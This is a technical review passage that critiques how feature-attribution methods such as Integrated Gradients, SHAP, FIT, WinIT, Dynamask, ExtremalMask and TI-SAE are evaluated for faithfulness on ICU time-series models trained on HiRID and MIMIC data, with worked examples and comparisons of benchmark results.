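A removal score means little without the score of a random ranking for the same model. In the synthetic tests by Turbé and colleagues, random rankings reached 0.61 on the convolutional network and 0.30 on the transformer, so KernelSHAP's 0.63 on the convolutional network is barely better than chance. On heart recordings, KernelSHAP did slightly worse than a random ranking with the LSTM (0.173 against 0.182). Fan and colleagues included a random control in their tests on MIMIC-IV. The mortality comparison in *TIMING* has none, so it is unclear whether ContraLSP's CPD of 0.013 is better than chance.

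A sound test also uses several removal rules and reports the result for each one, because a single average would hide any change in the methods' ranking from rule to rule. Šimić and colleagues suggest zeros or averages, a Laplace filter (which replaces each value with the local bend of the curve) and a few rules of other kinds. For a patient's grid, it makes sense to include one rule that deletes the measurement along with its mask and one that keeps the mask. If a method ranks first under every rule, the choice of rule is unlikely to explain its lead.

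Finally, a test needs a measure of uncertainty. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) repeated its tests on synthetic series five times at each of four noise levels. For a transformer, DeepSHAP scored 0.84 (standard deviation 0.25) and Integrated Gradients scored 0.74 (standard deviation 0.13), a difference smaller than either standard deviation. Because all the methods explain the same patients, researchers can compare two methods more precisely by computing the difference between their scores for each patient and reporting the average difference with its confidence interval.

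## Do attributions stay consistent from one time step, and one training run, to the next?

The removal tests in the previous section evaluate one attribution map at a time. A model that predicts every five minutes needs a new map for every prediction, and a hospital that retrains its model gets new maps for the same patients. If the maps change sharply, either the attribution method is unstable or the model uses the record differently each time.

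### Combining 2,016 maps

Explaining one outcome over a seven-day HiRID stay requires 2,016 attribution maps, each covering 2,016 time steps and 231 variables, for a total of about 939 million scores. In a causal model, about half of these scores must be zero because they belong to inputs that come after the prediction.

Yadav and Subbian point out that there is no clear way to combine the maps. An analyst could average them, merge them in a rolling window, or do something else. A small invented example shows what is at stake. It gives the scores of three blood pressure values, in percentage points of risk above the baseline:

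| Prediction at | 10:00 value | 10:05 value | 10:10 value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10:05 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 10:10 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Each row explains one prediction, and each column shows one measurement's attributions across the later predictions. For a linear method such as Integrated Gradients, the average of the rows explains the average prediction. The last row minus the row before it explains the change in predicted risk over the last five minutes, provided the baseline prediction stayed the same. The axioms define what each combination means, but the analyst still has to choose one. A doctor who wants to know why an alarm just went off needs the difference, while one who wants to know why the risk was high all night needs the average.

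The last two rows differ in every cell, although the model gave 5 points to the newest value and 1 to the value before it both times. If we line up the scores by the age of the measurement instead of by clock time, the two maps are identical.

### Two patients with circulatory failure

Yadav and Subbian applied 14 attribution methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure in HiRID. The model was a causal version of CrossFormer, a transformer that embeds short segments of the series rather than single steps. For each of two patients with complete seven-day records, they compared the attribution maps for two neighbouring time steps. These steps were about 17 hours into the stay for one patient and on the fourth day for the other.

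The attribution maps from the gradient, SHAP and removal methods changed considerably between the two time steps, which were five minutes apart. Yadav and Subbian consider this a flaw, because the condition of a patient already in circulatory failure should not change much in that time. They also found that the gradient and SHAP methods scored the current step highest and gave almost no attribution to earlier steps.

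These two findings may overlap. If a model relies mostly on the newest values, the high scores shift by one column at every step, as in the table above, so the maps look different even when the model's behaviour is constant. Neighbouring steps can also fall in different segments, which could add to the difference. GradientSHAP also draws random baselines, so two runs on the same prediction would differ somewhat. Running each method twice on the same step would have shown how much of the change was sampling noise.

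Maps that give past time steps almost no attribution may also be faithful. The definition of circulatory failure in this task depends on lactate, blood pressure and drugs that support the circulation, and their latest values probably contain most of the information needed for the prediction. However, the task is to predict failure in patients who are not yet in it, and the captions describe both patients as being in failure at the chosen time steps. If that is right, the maps explain predictions that the task doesn't define. Elsewhere the same periods appear as times of "elevated risk", which would be less of a problem.

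Yadav and Subbian prefer mask-learning methods, whose maps were smoother and showed scores rising before the onset of failure. They judged this mainly by eye, on two patients, and didn't remove the highlighted cells to see whether the prediction changed. A map that gave every cell the same score would be perfectly smooth but would contain no information about the model. Their comparison also mixes mask methods, which produced one map for the whole stay, with gradient methods, which produced one for each prediction. RETAIN, one of the 14 methods, is a separate network with its own attention weights, so its map can't explain the CrossFormer.

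*Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction* reports the opposite result for a transformer that forecasts blood glucose. The transformer has a separate attention map for each of the 4 or 12 future values it predicts, and the maps barely differed. But all of these forecasts use the same input, whereas the HiRID model receives new measurements at every step.

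### Can a future measurement receive a score?

Yadav and Subbian report that attribution maps from occlusion, ablation and permutation often include scores for measurements taken after the prediction. They conclude that these methods use future information to explain past events, which violates clinical causality.

In a causal model, the prediction at step 199 doesn't depend on any value from step 200 onwards, so sensitivity (b), the dummy axiom, requires those values to have scores of zero. Cell-by-cell removal also gives them zero, because replacing one of them can't change the prediction. A nonzero score must therefore come from how the score was computed or from a fault in the model, and there are several possible causes.

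Occlusion can remove a window of cells together. Suppose a window covers the six steps up to the prediction and the six steps after it, and removing it lowers the predicted risk by 6 points. If the software assigns this effect to every cell in the window, the six later steps get a score even though the whole effect came from the earlier ones.

Random variation between runs is more likely for ablation and permutation, which Yadav and Subbian ran on one cell at a time. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. If dropout is still on during the explanation, the output changes from run to run regardless of what the analyst removes. Removing one cell among 465,696 usually has a tiny effect, so this noise could be much larger than the effect, and rescaling the heatmap would make the noise visible. Yadav and Subbian describe the maps as resembling Gaussian noise,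 which fits this account.

The analyst may also have explained the wrong output. If the software adds up the predictions for all steps, the score for a value at step 200 reflects its effect on all predictions from step 200 onward.

Finally, the model may not be causal. If a segment contains steps 197 to 200 and the causal mask only separates whole segments, the prediction at step 199 can use a value from step 200. Such a leak would also make the model look more accurate. The causal CrossFormer reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.68, against 0.35 for a standard transformer with 57 times as many parameters, though a better design could also explain the gap. Yadav and Subbian report scores for future steps only for the removal methods, which is evidence against a leak because a leak should also show up in the gradients. But a leak of a few steps would be hard to see on a heatmap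 that covers a week.

With dropout off, changing every value after step 199 and rerunning the model tests whether the attribution scores for those later steps are artefacts. If the prediction at step 199 changes, the model leaks future information and the scores may be correct. Otherwise, they are artefacts.

### FIT and WinIT

Several methods avoid the stack of maps by giving each cell a single score for the whole stay. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which asks how well a new measurement alone accounts for the latest change in the prediction:

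FIT(S, t) = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) − KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1,S})

Here p_t is the prediction from everything known at step t, and p_{t−1} is the prediction one step earlier. p_{t−1,S} uses the earlier record plus the new values of the variables in S, and a generative model supplies the other new values. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal.

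Suppose the risk was 10% at the previous step and is now 30%:

| New values known | Predicted risk | FIT score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 0.154 |
| Lactate only | 25% | 0.147 |
| Blood pressure only | 10% | 0 |
| Heart rate only | 5% | −0.170 |

Lactate alone explains nearly the whole rise, while heart rate alone moves the prediction in the opposite direction. A finding that explained a fall in risk would also score above zero, so a positive score doesn't mean that a finding raised the risk.

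If the risk is 30% at both steps, the first term in FIT's formula is zero and no variable can score above zero, even if the model relies heavily on lactate. FIT is designed to explain changes in the prediction, so its scores appear and disappear with those changes. The abrupt maps that Yadav and Subbian criticise follow from this design.

FIT also scores a measurement only for its effect on the prediction at the same step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, using simulated series with and without a delay between a spike and its effect on the outcome. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve for finding the spike, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.80 without the delay to 0.002 with it.

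Their own method, WinIT, compares two removals. Let R(a…b) be the absolute change in the prediction at step b when one variable is unknown from step a to step b. The score of that variable's value at step a is

R(a…b) − R(a+1…b)

and for a = b it is simply R(b…b). On an hourly grid, suppose a high lactate result arrives at 8:00 and forward-filling repeats it at 9:00 and 10:00. Hiding only the 10:00 value changes the 10:00 risk by 1 point, because a generative model can guess it from the earlier ones. Hiding the last two changes the risk by 2 points, and hiding all three by 15. The scores are then 13 for the original result and 1 for each copy, which is a sensible division for clinical grids. They add up to 15, the effect of hiding the variable throughout.

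WinIT then averages each value's scores over the predictions in a window, so the final scores no longer add up in this way. In Leung and colleagues' tests on the simulated data, WinIT with a ten-step window scored 0.996 on the delayed spikes, compared with 0.88 for DeepLIFT and 0.42 for Integrated Gradients. On HiRID, ten steps would cover only 50 minutes, so the window would have to be much longer to attribute an effect to a measurement taken three hours earlier.

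### Masks and the smoothness penalty

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, proposed, looks for a small set of cells that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It gives each cell a number m between 0 and 1 and replaces the cell's value x with

m·x + (1 − m)·μ

where μ is, for example, the average of the variable over neighbouring steps. This mask is part of the explanation and has nothing to do with the mask for missing values. The computer adjusts all the numbers to minimise

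prediction error + λ_a · ‖sorted m − r_a‖² + λ_c · (jumps in m between neighbouring steps)

The list r_a contains zeros followed by ones, where a is the share of ones. If the analyst sets a to 0.2 for ten cells, the second term pushes two cells towards 1 and the rest towards 0. On the HiRID grid, setting a to 0.1 would highlight about 46,570 cells, even if the model used only a hundred.

The third term makes the map smooth. Suppose the model responds to a single five-minute fall in blood pressure, but the analyst's chosen share has the map highlight three cells. The fall takes up one cell, and the penalty is lowest when the other two are right beside it, so the map shows a fifteen-minute episode. Crabbé and van der Schaar say that avoiding quick variations could be a "prior belief", and the penalty is best read that way. It assumes that a patient's state changes gradually, but a network may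 well react to a single odd value. A smooth Dynamask map is therefore not evidence that the network itself behaves smoothly.

A fixed replacement can also mislead when a pattern repeats. If a signal has a regular spike every hour, flattening one spike creates an unusual record and may change the prediction, although the spike contained no news. ExtremalMask, which Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, introduced, therefore trains a small network NN to supply the replacements, together with the mask:

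minimise λ₁·Σ|m| + λ₂·Σ|NN(x)| + prediction error

The second term keeps replacements near zero unless another value helps to preserve the prediction. Without it, NN could copy the record, and every cell could have a mask of zero. In standardised data zero is the average, so putting zero in a cell that already holds the average changes nothing, and the cell gets no score. The same happens in Integrated Gradients with an average baseline.

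On simulated series with 200 steps and three variables, ExtremalMask found more of the informative cells than Integrated Gradients (recall averaged over thresholds was 0.78 against 0.45), but its precision was slightly lower (0.89 against 0.92). ExtremalMask's objective, given above, has no smoothness term, so its smooth HiRID maps need a different explanation from Dynamask's. This makes them somewhat better evidence than Dynamask's maps, but they are still not a test of faithfulness.

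Yadav and Subbian also argue that mask methods preserve causality, but whether they do depends on how masked values are replaced. Suppose lactate is 1 at 11:55 and at noon, and 5 at 12:05. A moving average over these three steps replaces the noon value with 2.3, so a result that had not arrived yet can raise the predicted risk at noon and affect the attribution score. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a version that averages only past values. Enguehard normally uses a bidirectional GRU, which reads the record forwards and backwards, but also tried one that reads only forwards.

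### Which axioms survive

*Time Interpret (2023)*, the software library that supplied eight of the 14 methods in the HiRID study, includes two variants of Integrated Gradients for sequences. Sequential Integrated Gradients, originally a method for language models, moves one step of the sequence at a time from the baseline to its real value and keeps the rest of the record at its real values. If the toy model's inputs a = 2 and b = 3 arrive at different steps, each scores 18, and the total is 36 instead of 18. Temporal Integrated Gradients returns a single map for each outcome, which can't be complete for every prediction because one set of scores can't add up to 2,016 different totals.

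| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (b) | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, one map per prediction | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | only within one step | yes | yes |
| FIT | no | no | no |
| WinIT | for one variable within the window, before averaging | yes | no |
| Dynamask | no | no | no |
| ExtremalMask | no | yes, at the exact minimum | no |

FIT breaks sensitivity (b) because its generative model predicts the other values from the known ones. A haematocrit result that the network doesn't use can receive attribution because it helps predict the haemoglobin. WinIT's generative model uses only the past, so hiding an unused variable changes nothing. Dynamask can highlight unused cells to reach the chosen mask area or to avoid an abrupt change in the mask between time steps.

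All six methods satisfy implementation invariance if the replacements, starting points and random numbers are the same, since they use only the model's outputs and slopes. But masks don't divide a prediction among the inputs. On the toy model, with zeros as replacements, an ExtremalMask-style objective gives both a and b a score very close to 1, because the output requires both. If either of two findings is enough to preserve a prediction, Dynamask can keep one and drop the other, and its objective doesn't determine which.

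### A thousand training runs

Neural networks start from random weights, so training the same design twice on the same data gives two different networks. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM with random starting weights to predict death and to classify how ill patients were. They compared the versions' attention scores for the same patient.

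The attention scores were significantly inconsistent, and the networks did not reliably focus on the same combinations of variable and time. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions, which is a good reason not to show a doctor one network's attention map as the reason for a prediction. The networks could still have relied on the same measurements, because attention weights violate implementation invariance. As the dispute over attention showed, very different weights can produce nearly the same output. Integrated Gradients maps for the same 1,000 networks would help to show whether the networks relied on the same measurements. If those maps agreed while the attention scores did not, the networks would probably differ only in their internal computations.

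### A faulty explanation or a different model?

Even a perfectly faithful method should give different maps for models that use different inputs. Take the earlier patient, whose haemoglobin (H) and haematocrit (K) are both two standard deviations below average. Three models can be almost equally accurate and still divide the credit between these closely related measurements differently. With an average patient as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives:

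| Logit | Score of haemoglobin | Score of haematocrit | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −H | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −K | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −(H + K)/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All of these scores are correct. A laboratory error in the haematocrit alone would change the second model's output but not the first's. An explanation that gave all three models the same map would hide this weakness. Agreement between training runs therefore does not prove faithfulness, because a method that ignored the network entirely would produce the same map for every run.

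To find the source of a disagreement, an analyst can first explain one network twice to measure the method's own noise, then change the disputed measurements in the record and run both networks. If their outputs respond differently, the models differ and the attribution maps may be right. Adding up the scores of closely related variables can also help, as it removes the disagreement completely in the table. The comparison should use patients for whom the networks predict about the same risk, because two models with equal AUCs can still give one patient risks of 10% and 30%. Scores that satisfy completeness must then add up to different totals.

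Averaging the attribution maps of many networks produces a more stable map, but that map no longer explains the single network deployed on the ward. *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* estimates the uncertainty of each score and prioritises cells with a high score and low uncertainty. It also penalises variance while fitting the masks, so part of any stability in its maps comes from the penalty.

How to respond to a real difference in attributions depends on what they are used for. An auditor of a deployed model needs the attribution map for that model, even if another training run would have produced a different map. If the aim is to learn which findings predict circulatory failure, there is reason to distrust any ranking that changes with the random starting weights, because the data evidently don't determine it.

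## Which methods proved most faithful on hospital data?

Two studies from 2026 each compared a range of attribution methods on several hospital models, with a random ranking as a control. Integrated Gradients clearly beat the control in both. The results for attention, Shapley estimates and learned masks are harder to reconcile.

### Nine pairings on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues trained three models on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The models were StageNet (a recurrent network designed for health records), a transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. This gave nine pairings of model and task. In each pairing, they explained about 1,000 random samples and scored every method by

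comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

The table shows how often the method in each row outscored the method in each column. Gradient-weighted attention needs attention layers, so only six pairings include it.

| | Random | LIME | DeepLIFT | GIM | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
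| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | – | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | – | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Nine pairings are too few to distinguish every method from chance. If each comparison were a coin toss, a method would win all nine only once in 512 tries, so Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP almost certainly do better than chance. But a method would win six or more about 25% of the time, so DeepLIFT and LIME may be no better than random scores on these models. Chance would also produce at least four wins in six 34% of the time, which is too often to rank gradient-weighted attention above Integrated Gradients. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest because the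 pairings share patients and the models share parts.

Fan and colleagues describe the transformer on length of stay as the one exception to the success of gradient-weighted attention. They blame the model, whose accuracy was 24%, against 58% to 59% for the other two. But Integrated Gradients beat gradient-weighted attention twice, and the weak model can explain only one of those results. The explanation is also doubtful, because a faithful method should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one. A better reason to set this result aside is that a model that has learned little may barely respond when any input is removed, so the differences between methods would be mostly noise.

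The ketoacidosis task has a different weakness, which is that very few samples were positive. The transformer's accuracy (99.7%) and F1 score (0.09, a combination of precision and recall) imply at most about 3 in 1,000. Evaluating the methods on 1,000 randomly chosen samples therefore tests almost entirely how well they explain predictions that a patient will not develop the condition.

DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, each time on a model with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that attention self-repair is the cause, but DeepLIFT also has no rule for products of activations, which occur twice in an attention layer. GIM ranked first only on a model without attention, where it is practically the same as gradient times input. Fan and colleagues suggest that GIM's benefits may appear only in much larger transformers.

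Earlier benchmarks were narrower. According to Fan and colleagues, the 2022 evaluation by Meng and others on MIMIC-IV did not compare different tasks. The 2024 comparison by Brankovic and others did, but it did not test every model on every task, and neither study covered the newer attention-based methods. Brankovic and others gave their verdict on popular explanation methods in their subtitle, "Untrustworthy but could be useful".

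### Five models and three removal rules

Yeo and colleagues ran a larger comparison, on 48-hour records from 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV. The tasks were predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days. They used five models:

- a transformer that reads each value as one of several bins
- the same transformer with pretraining
- HyMaTE, which combines Mamba with a transformer
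- BAT, which applies attention along both the time and the variable axis of a grid
- STraTS, a transformer that reads the raw values

With two databases and three tasks, this makes 30 combinations. The table gives the average AOPC for comprehensiveness, with each removed measurement replaced by the patient's nearest other measurement of the same variable. Higher is better. TI-SAE is Yeo and colleagues' own method, and TSR (temporal saliency rescaling) is Ismail and colleagues' two-step procedure, which scores time steps and variables separately.

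| | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | .086 | .076 | .097 | .043 | .016 |
| TSR | .063 | .054 | .062 | .037 | .071 |
| Integrated Gradients | .060 | .051 | .049 | .031 | .067 |
| Attention weights | .053 | .019 | .051 | – | .016 |
| WinIT | .020 | .030 | .032 | .021 | .032 |
| Dynamask | .019 | .032 | .012 | .028 | .034 |
| TimeSHAP | .009 | .011 | .012 | .016 | .029 |
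| Random | .002 | .003 | .002 | .006 | .007 |

Integrated Gradients scores 5 to 30 times as high as the random ranking. TSR does slightly better on every model but takes much more computation.

The ranking changes with the removal rule. Yeo and colleagues also tried deleting the event and replacing its value with the variable's median. These are the leaders under each rule:

| Removal rule | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
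|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest measurement | TI-SAE, .086 | TI-SAE, .076 | TI-SAE, .097 | TI-SAE, .043 | TSR, .071 |
| Deletion | TI-SAE, .197 | TI-SAE, .071 | Attention, .143 | TSR, .100 | Dynamask, .252 |
| Median | Integrated Gradients, .100 | Integrated Gradients, .086 | TI-SAE, .099 | TSR, .071 | Integrated Gradients, .106 |

TI-SAE leads on four models under the first rule, two under the second and one under the third. Yeo and colleagues treat the nearest-measurement rule as their main one because it produces the most realistic records. It is also the narrowest test and, like carrying the last value forward, gives little credit for a lactate level that has been high all day.

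The median rule, on the other hand, suits Integrated Gradients, because the rule's replacement value is the same as the method's baseline. Yeo and colleagues tried both a zero embedding and a median value as that baseline and kept the median because it gave better faithfulness, which was generous to a competing method.

The way Yeo and colleagues rank events probably also works against Integrated Gradients under all three rules. They rank events by the absolute size of their scores, but their AOPC is signed, as a few negative results show. The effects of events that raise the prediction and events that lower it can therefore cancel when they are removed together. In the *TIMING* experiment described earlier, ranking the same Integrated Gradients scores by sign instead of size greatly increased the effect of removal. TI-SAE is less prone to this problem because its training favours evidence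 for the predicted class.

Faithfulness scores can also change with the patients. Yeo and colleagues applied their transformer, trained to predict death in MIMIC-III, to later patients in MIMIC-IV. Its AUC hardly changed (0.861 and 0.864), but the AOPC of Integrated Gradients fell from .086 to .045. Attention weights stayed at about .10, and TI-SAE fell from .149 to .130. If the model had become less responsive to removed inputs in general, all three scores would have fallen, so the new patients seem to have been harder for Integrated Gradients in particular. Both databases come from the same hospital, and a different hospital could produce larger changes.

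### A method trained close to the test

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's hidden states from a small number of reusable patterns. TI-SAE (Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder) learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns, each tied to a few variables and up to four time windows. One pattern combines rising urea and creatinine with falling urine output, which suggests acute kidney injury. Unlike a heatmap, the dictionary is the same for every patient.

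A second network, the selector, then picks the windows that matter for one prediction. During its training, the risk model and the dictionary stay fixed, and the selector minimises

(z_keep − z)² + 0.1 · max(0, 0.5 − c·(z_full − z_drop))

Here z is the risk model's logit, computed from the selected windows alone (z_keep), without them (z_drop), or from all windows (z_full). The sign c is +1 or −1, depending on the predicted class. The first term is small when the selected windows are enough to reproduce the prediction, as in a sufficiency test. The second is small when removing them moves the prediction away from its class, as in a comprehensiveness test. The training objective therefore resembles the test, although its removals act on hidden states and the test's act on the record, whereas Integrated Gradients is not trained on anything similar.

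The selector is essential to TI-SAE's lead. When Yeo and colleagues instead picked windows by how active they were, AOPC fell to between .006 and .037. Picking them by gradient times activation gave .014 to .035. Both alternatives scored below Integrated Gradients on every model. The lead also depends on the dictionary, not just the training objective. When they trained the selector directly on the hidden states, without the dictionary, to explain predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, it reached only .038, compared with .149 for the full method and .086 for Integrated Gradients.

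TI-SAE fails on STraTS, where it scores about the same as raw attention weights. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to STraTS averaging the input and output of each layer, which makes the hidden states of different events increasingly alike. A hospital would therefore have to test TI-SAE on its own model before relying on it, whereas Integrated Gradients gave a usable ranking on all five models.

### Severe values and influential values

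Yeo and colleagues also compared each map with the SOFA scale of organ failure. They marked a measurement as severe if it earned at least one SOFA point, such as a platelet count below 150 or a creatinine above 1.2. They computed an AUC, the chance that a random severe measurement has a higher attribution than a random non-severe one. Random attributions would give an AUC of 0.50. The ranges cover the five models, and the AOPC values use the nearest-measurement rule.

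| | Agreement with SOFA (AUC) | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| TSR | .566–.625 | .037–.071 |
| WinIT | .565–.621 | .020–.032 |
| TI-SAE | .536–.614 | .016–.097 |
| Integrated Gradients | .545–.596 | .031–.067 |
| Attention weights | .539–.570 | .016–.053 |
| TimeSHAP | .512–.519 | .009–.029 |
| Dynamask | .493–.510 | .012–.034 |
| Random | .502 | .002–.007 |

WinIT agrees best with SOFA on two of the five models, yet its AOPC is only one-third to two-thirds that of Integrated Gradients. A doctor who judged the maps by eye would probably prefer WinIT, even though the measurements it highlights have less effect on the prediction. (The version tested was an adaptation that removes events instead of generating replacements, so the original might score differently.)

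When STraTS predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV, Dynamask had an AOPC of .204, more than twice the .093 for Integrated Gradients, but its agreement with SOFA was .484, slightly worse than chance. The measurements that most influenced the model were apparently not the ones that score as severe on SOFA.

The model may still have been using medically reasonable information. SOFA does not include lactate, so an attribution map that correctly showed a model relying on lactate would get no credit for it here. SOFA also scores each organ separately and misses trends, and Yeo and colleagues call it a minimal surrogate for clinical relevance.

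TI-SAE's developers had to weigh faithfulness against agreement with SOFA when choosing which layer of the pretrained transformer to use. For predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, the earliest layer gave an AOPC of .216 and the next one .091. They chose the second because agreement with SOFA at the earliest layer was close to random on several tasks. This is defensible for a tool meant to describe clinical concepts, but an auditor looking for a model's flaws would want the more faithful layer.

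### Why do Shapley estimates range from good to nearly random?

KernelSHAP beat the random ranking in all nine of Fan and colleagues' pairings, while TimeSHAP, which adapts KernelSHAP to sequences, did only slightly better than random in the study by Yeo and colleagues. These results conflict partly because the studies report them differently. In Yeo and colleagues' detailed tables, TimeSHAP beats the random ranking in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, task and database, so it would also look excellent in a table of wins, which would leave out how small those wins are.

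TimeSHAP's shortcuts probably explain much of its low score. It groups most cells together and estimates separate scores only for those where an important event meets an important variable. Once a test has removed those cells, its scores are little help in choosing what to remove next. The results for long stays in MIMIC-III with STraTS fit this explanation. Removing the top 10% of events changed the prediction by .030, and removing the top 50% changed it by .033. With Integrated Gradients, the change grew from .044 to .085. TimeSHAP is therefore better suited to finding a handful of influential measurements than to ranking a whole record.

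The gap between TimeSHAP and Integrated Gradients also depends on the removal rule. It is much smaller with median replacement, where TimeSHAP scores .047 to .087 and Integrated Gradients .069 to .106, than with the nearest-measurement rule. Sampling noise may contribute to the remaining gap, since Bento and colleagues found that TimeSHAP's results varied widely between runs even with thousands of samples.

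A third result comes from medical text. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, explained a transformer that judges whether published medical studies used rigorous methods. They took 200 studies, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of predicted probabilities, so difficult cases were overrepresented. Their AOPC avoids cancellation by removing words with positive scores and words with negative scores separately:

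| | All words | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, partition version | .222 | .277 | .037 |
| Integrated Gradients | .225 | .326 | .026 |

The two methods tie overall, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±.022. The partition version of SHAP places neighbouring words in nested groups and divides the credit first between groups, then within them. Zhou and colleagues report that it needed only 86 model evaluations for a 512-token text. Grouping worked well here, perhaps because neighbouring words in a sentence form more natural groups than measurements taken in the same hour.

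Integrated Gradients does better on positive words and SHAP on negative ones, which may reflect the baseline. Zhou and colleagues used a blank text as the baseline, and the model gave it an 11.7% probability of rigour. Most of the explanations therefore account for a rise from this low value, and they warn that this may inflate the scores of positive words.

Although the methods tie on faithfulness, their scores for individual words have a correlation of only 0.37. The rank correlation is 0.28, but the order of the thousands of words with scores near zero is probably mostly noise. Both methods picked out sensible terms such as "cohort", "pilot" and "blind". Removing words in the order given by either ranking can affect the prediction equally even when the rankings differ, especially if the text repeats its message. A reader who sees only one method's scores would not know that the other method's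 scores are equally faithful but different.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to run its own masking experiments on the classifier and then score each word. The scores had an AOPC of only .025 to .029 and cost about a dollar per text. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result may not hold for current models. The study's evidence on SHAP and Integrated Gradients is less likely to be outdated, but it comes from published articles, not patient notes.

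### Learned masks on grids and event lists

The studies disagree most about ExtremalMask. In *TIMING*, removing 20% of the cells lowered the predicted probability of death far more with ExtremalMask than with any other method. Yeo and colleagues found its faithfulness nearly random and left it out of their main comparison, along with two other methods that learn which cells to select.

The data format is the most likely reason. The model in *TIMING* was a GRU that took a grid of 32 variables as input, and ExtremalMask was designed for such grids. Most of Yeo and colleagues' models took lists of events, which become a mostly empty grid of more than 130 variables when converted. They had to wrap each model in an adapter to use ExtremalMask, and they attribute the poor results to these adaptations. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about using the method on event lists, but they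 don't refute its results on grids.

Dynamask ran on all five models, but its AOPC ranges from .012 on HyMaTE with nearest measurements to .252 on STraTS with deletion. It fits its mask using the same kind of replacement as the test. This should help it under every replacement rule, so it can't explain why Dynamask does so well on only one model. The summary table's figure of .034 for STraTS with nearest measurements is also uncertain, because the six detailed results average about .09. The higher figure would put Dynamask first on that model.

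### Attention weights, with and without gradients

An older comparison found attention weights almost useless. Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, trained LSTMs with attention on Medicare insurance claims to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. They also made two artificial sets of records in which known events determined the outcome. In one, only the presence of the events mattered, and in the other, recent events counted for more. If a patient had N known drivers, they checked how many of these were among the method's N highest-scored events:

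| | Presence only | Recency matters | Medicare claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | .993 | .805 | .305 |
| LRP | .993 | .818 | .264 |
| Attention (dot product) | .178 | .117 | .017 |
| Self-attention | .850 | .526 | – |

For the Medicare records, the "known drivers" were risk factors from the medical literature and from clinicians, so that column measures plausibility. The low values for SHAP and LRP could mean that the methods missed what the model used, or that the model used unlisted factors, such as gaps in care and hospital admissions, which also ranked high. The artificial records come closer to a test of faithfulness, because the LSTM had little besides the known drivers to learn from.

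Cheong and colleagues noticed that a slightly larger LSTM with a faster learning rate could predict equally well but match the known drivers less closely. They recommend using both the AUC and this match to decide when to stop training. That may produce a better model, but a closer match doesn't show that the explanation became more faithful, because the model changed too.

Dot-product attention probably performed poorly because each attention weight in an LSTM belongs to a hidden state that already summarises earlier events, so the weight is a weak measure of the importance of the event at that step. The weights were also almost uniform across events.

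Attention weights do better in Yeo and colleagues' models when the test deletes events. They then outperform Integrated Gradients on three of the four models with usable weights (.191 to .112 on the basic transformer), but they do worse on all four when the test replaces values with the median. An attention weight measures how much an event contributed to the attention average, and deletion removes the event from that average. Median replacement keeps the event and changes only its value, and the weight alone can't show whether that change matters to the model.

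Multiplying the weights by their gradients restores some of this missing information, which could explain why gradient-weighted attention did so well for Fan and colleagues. But they do not specify what replaced the removed entries, and Yeo and colleagues did not include the method. So nobody has shown whether its advantage over Integrated Gradients, which it beat in four of six pairings, would hold under a different removal rule.
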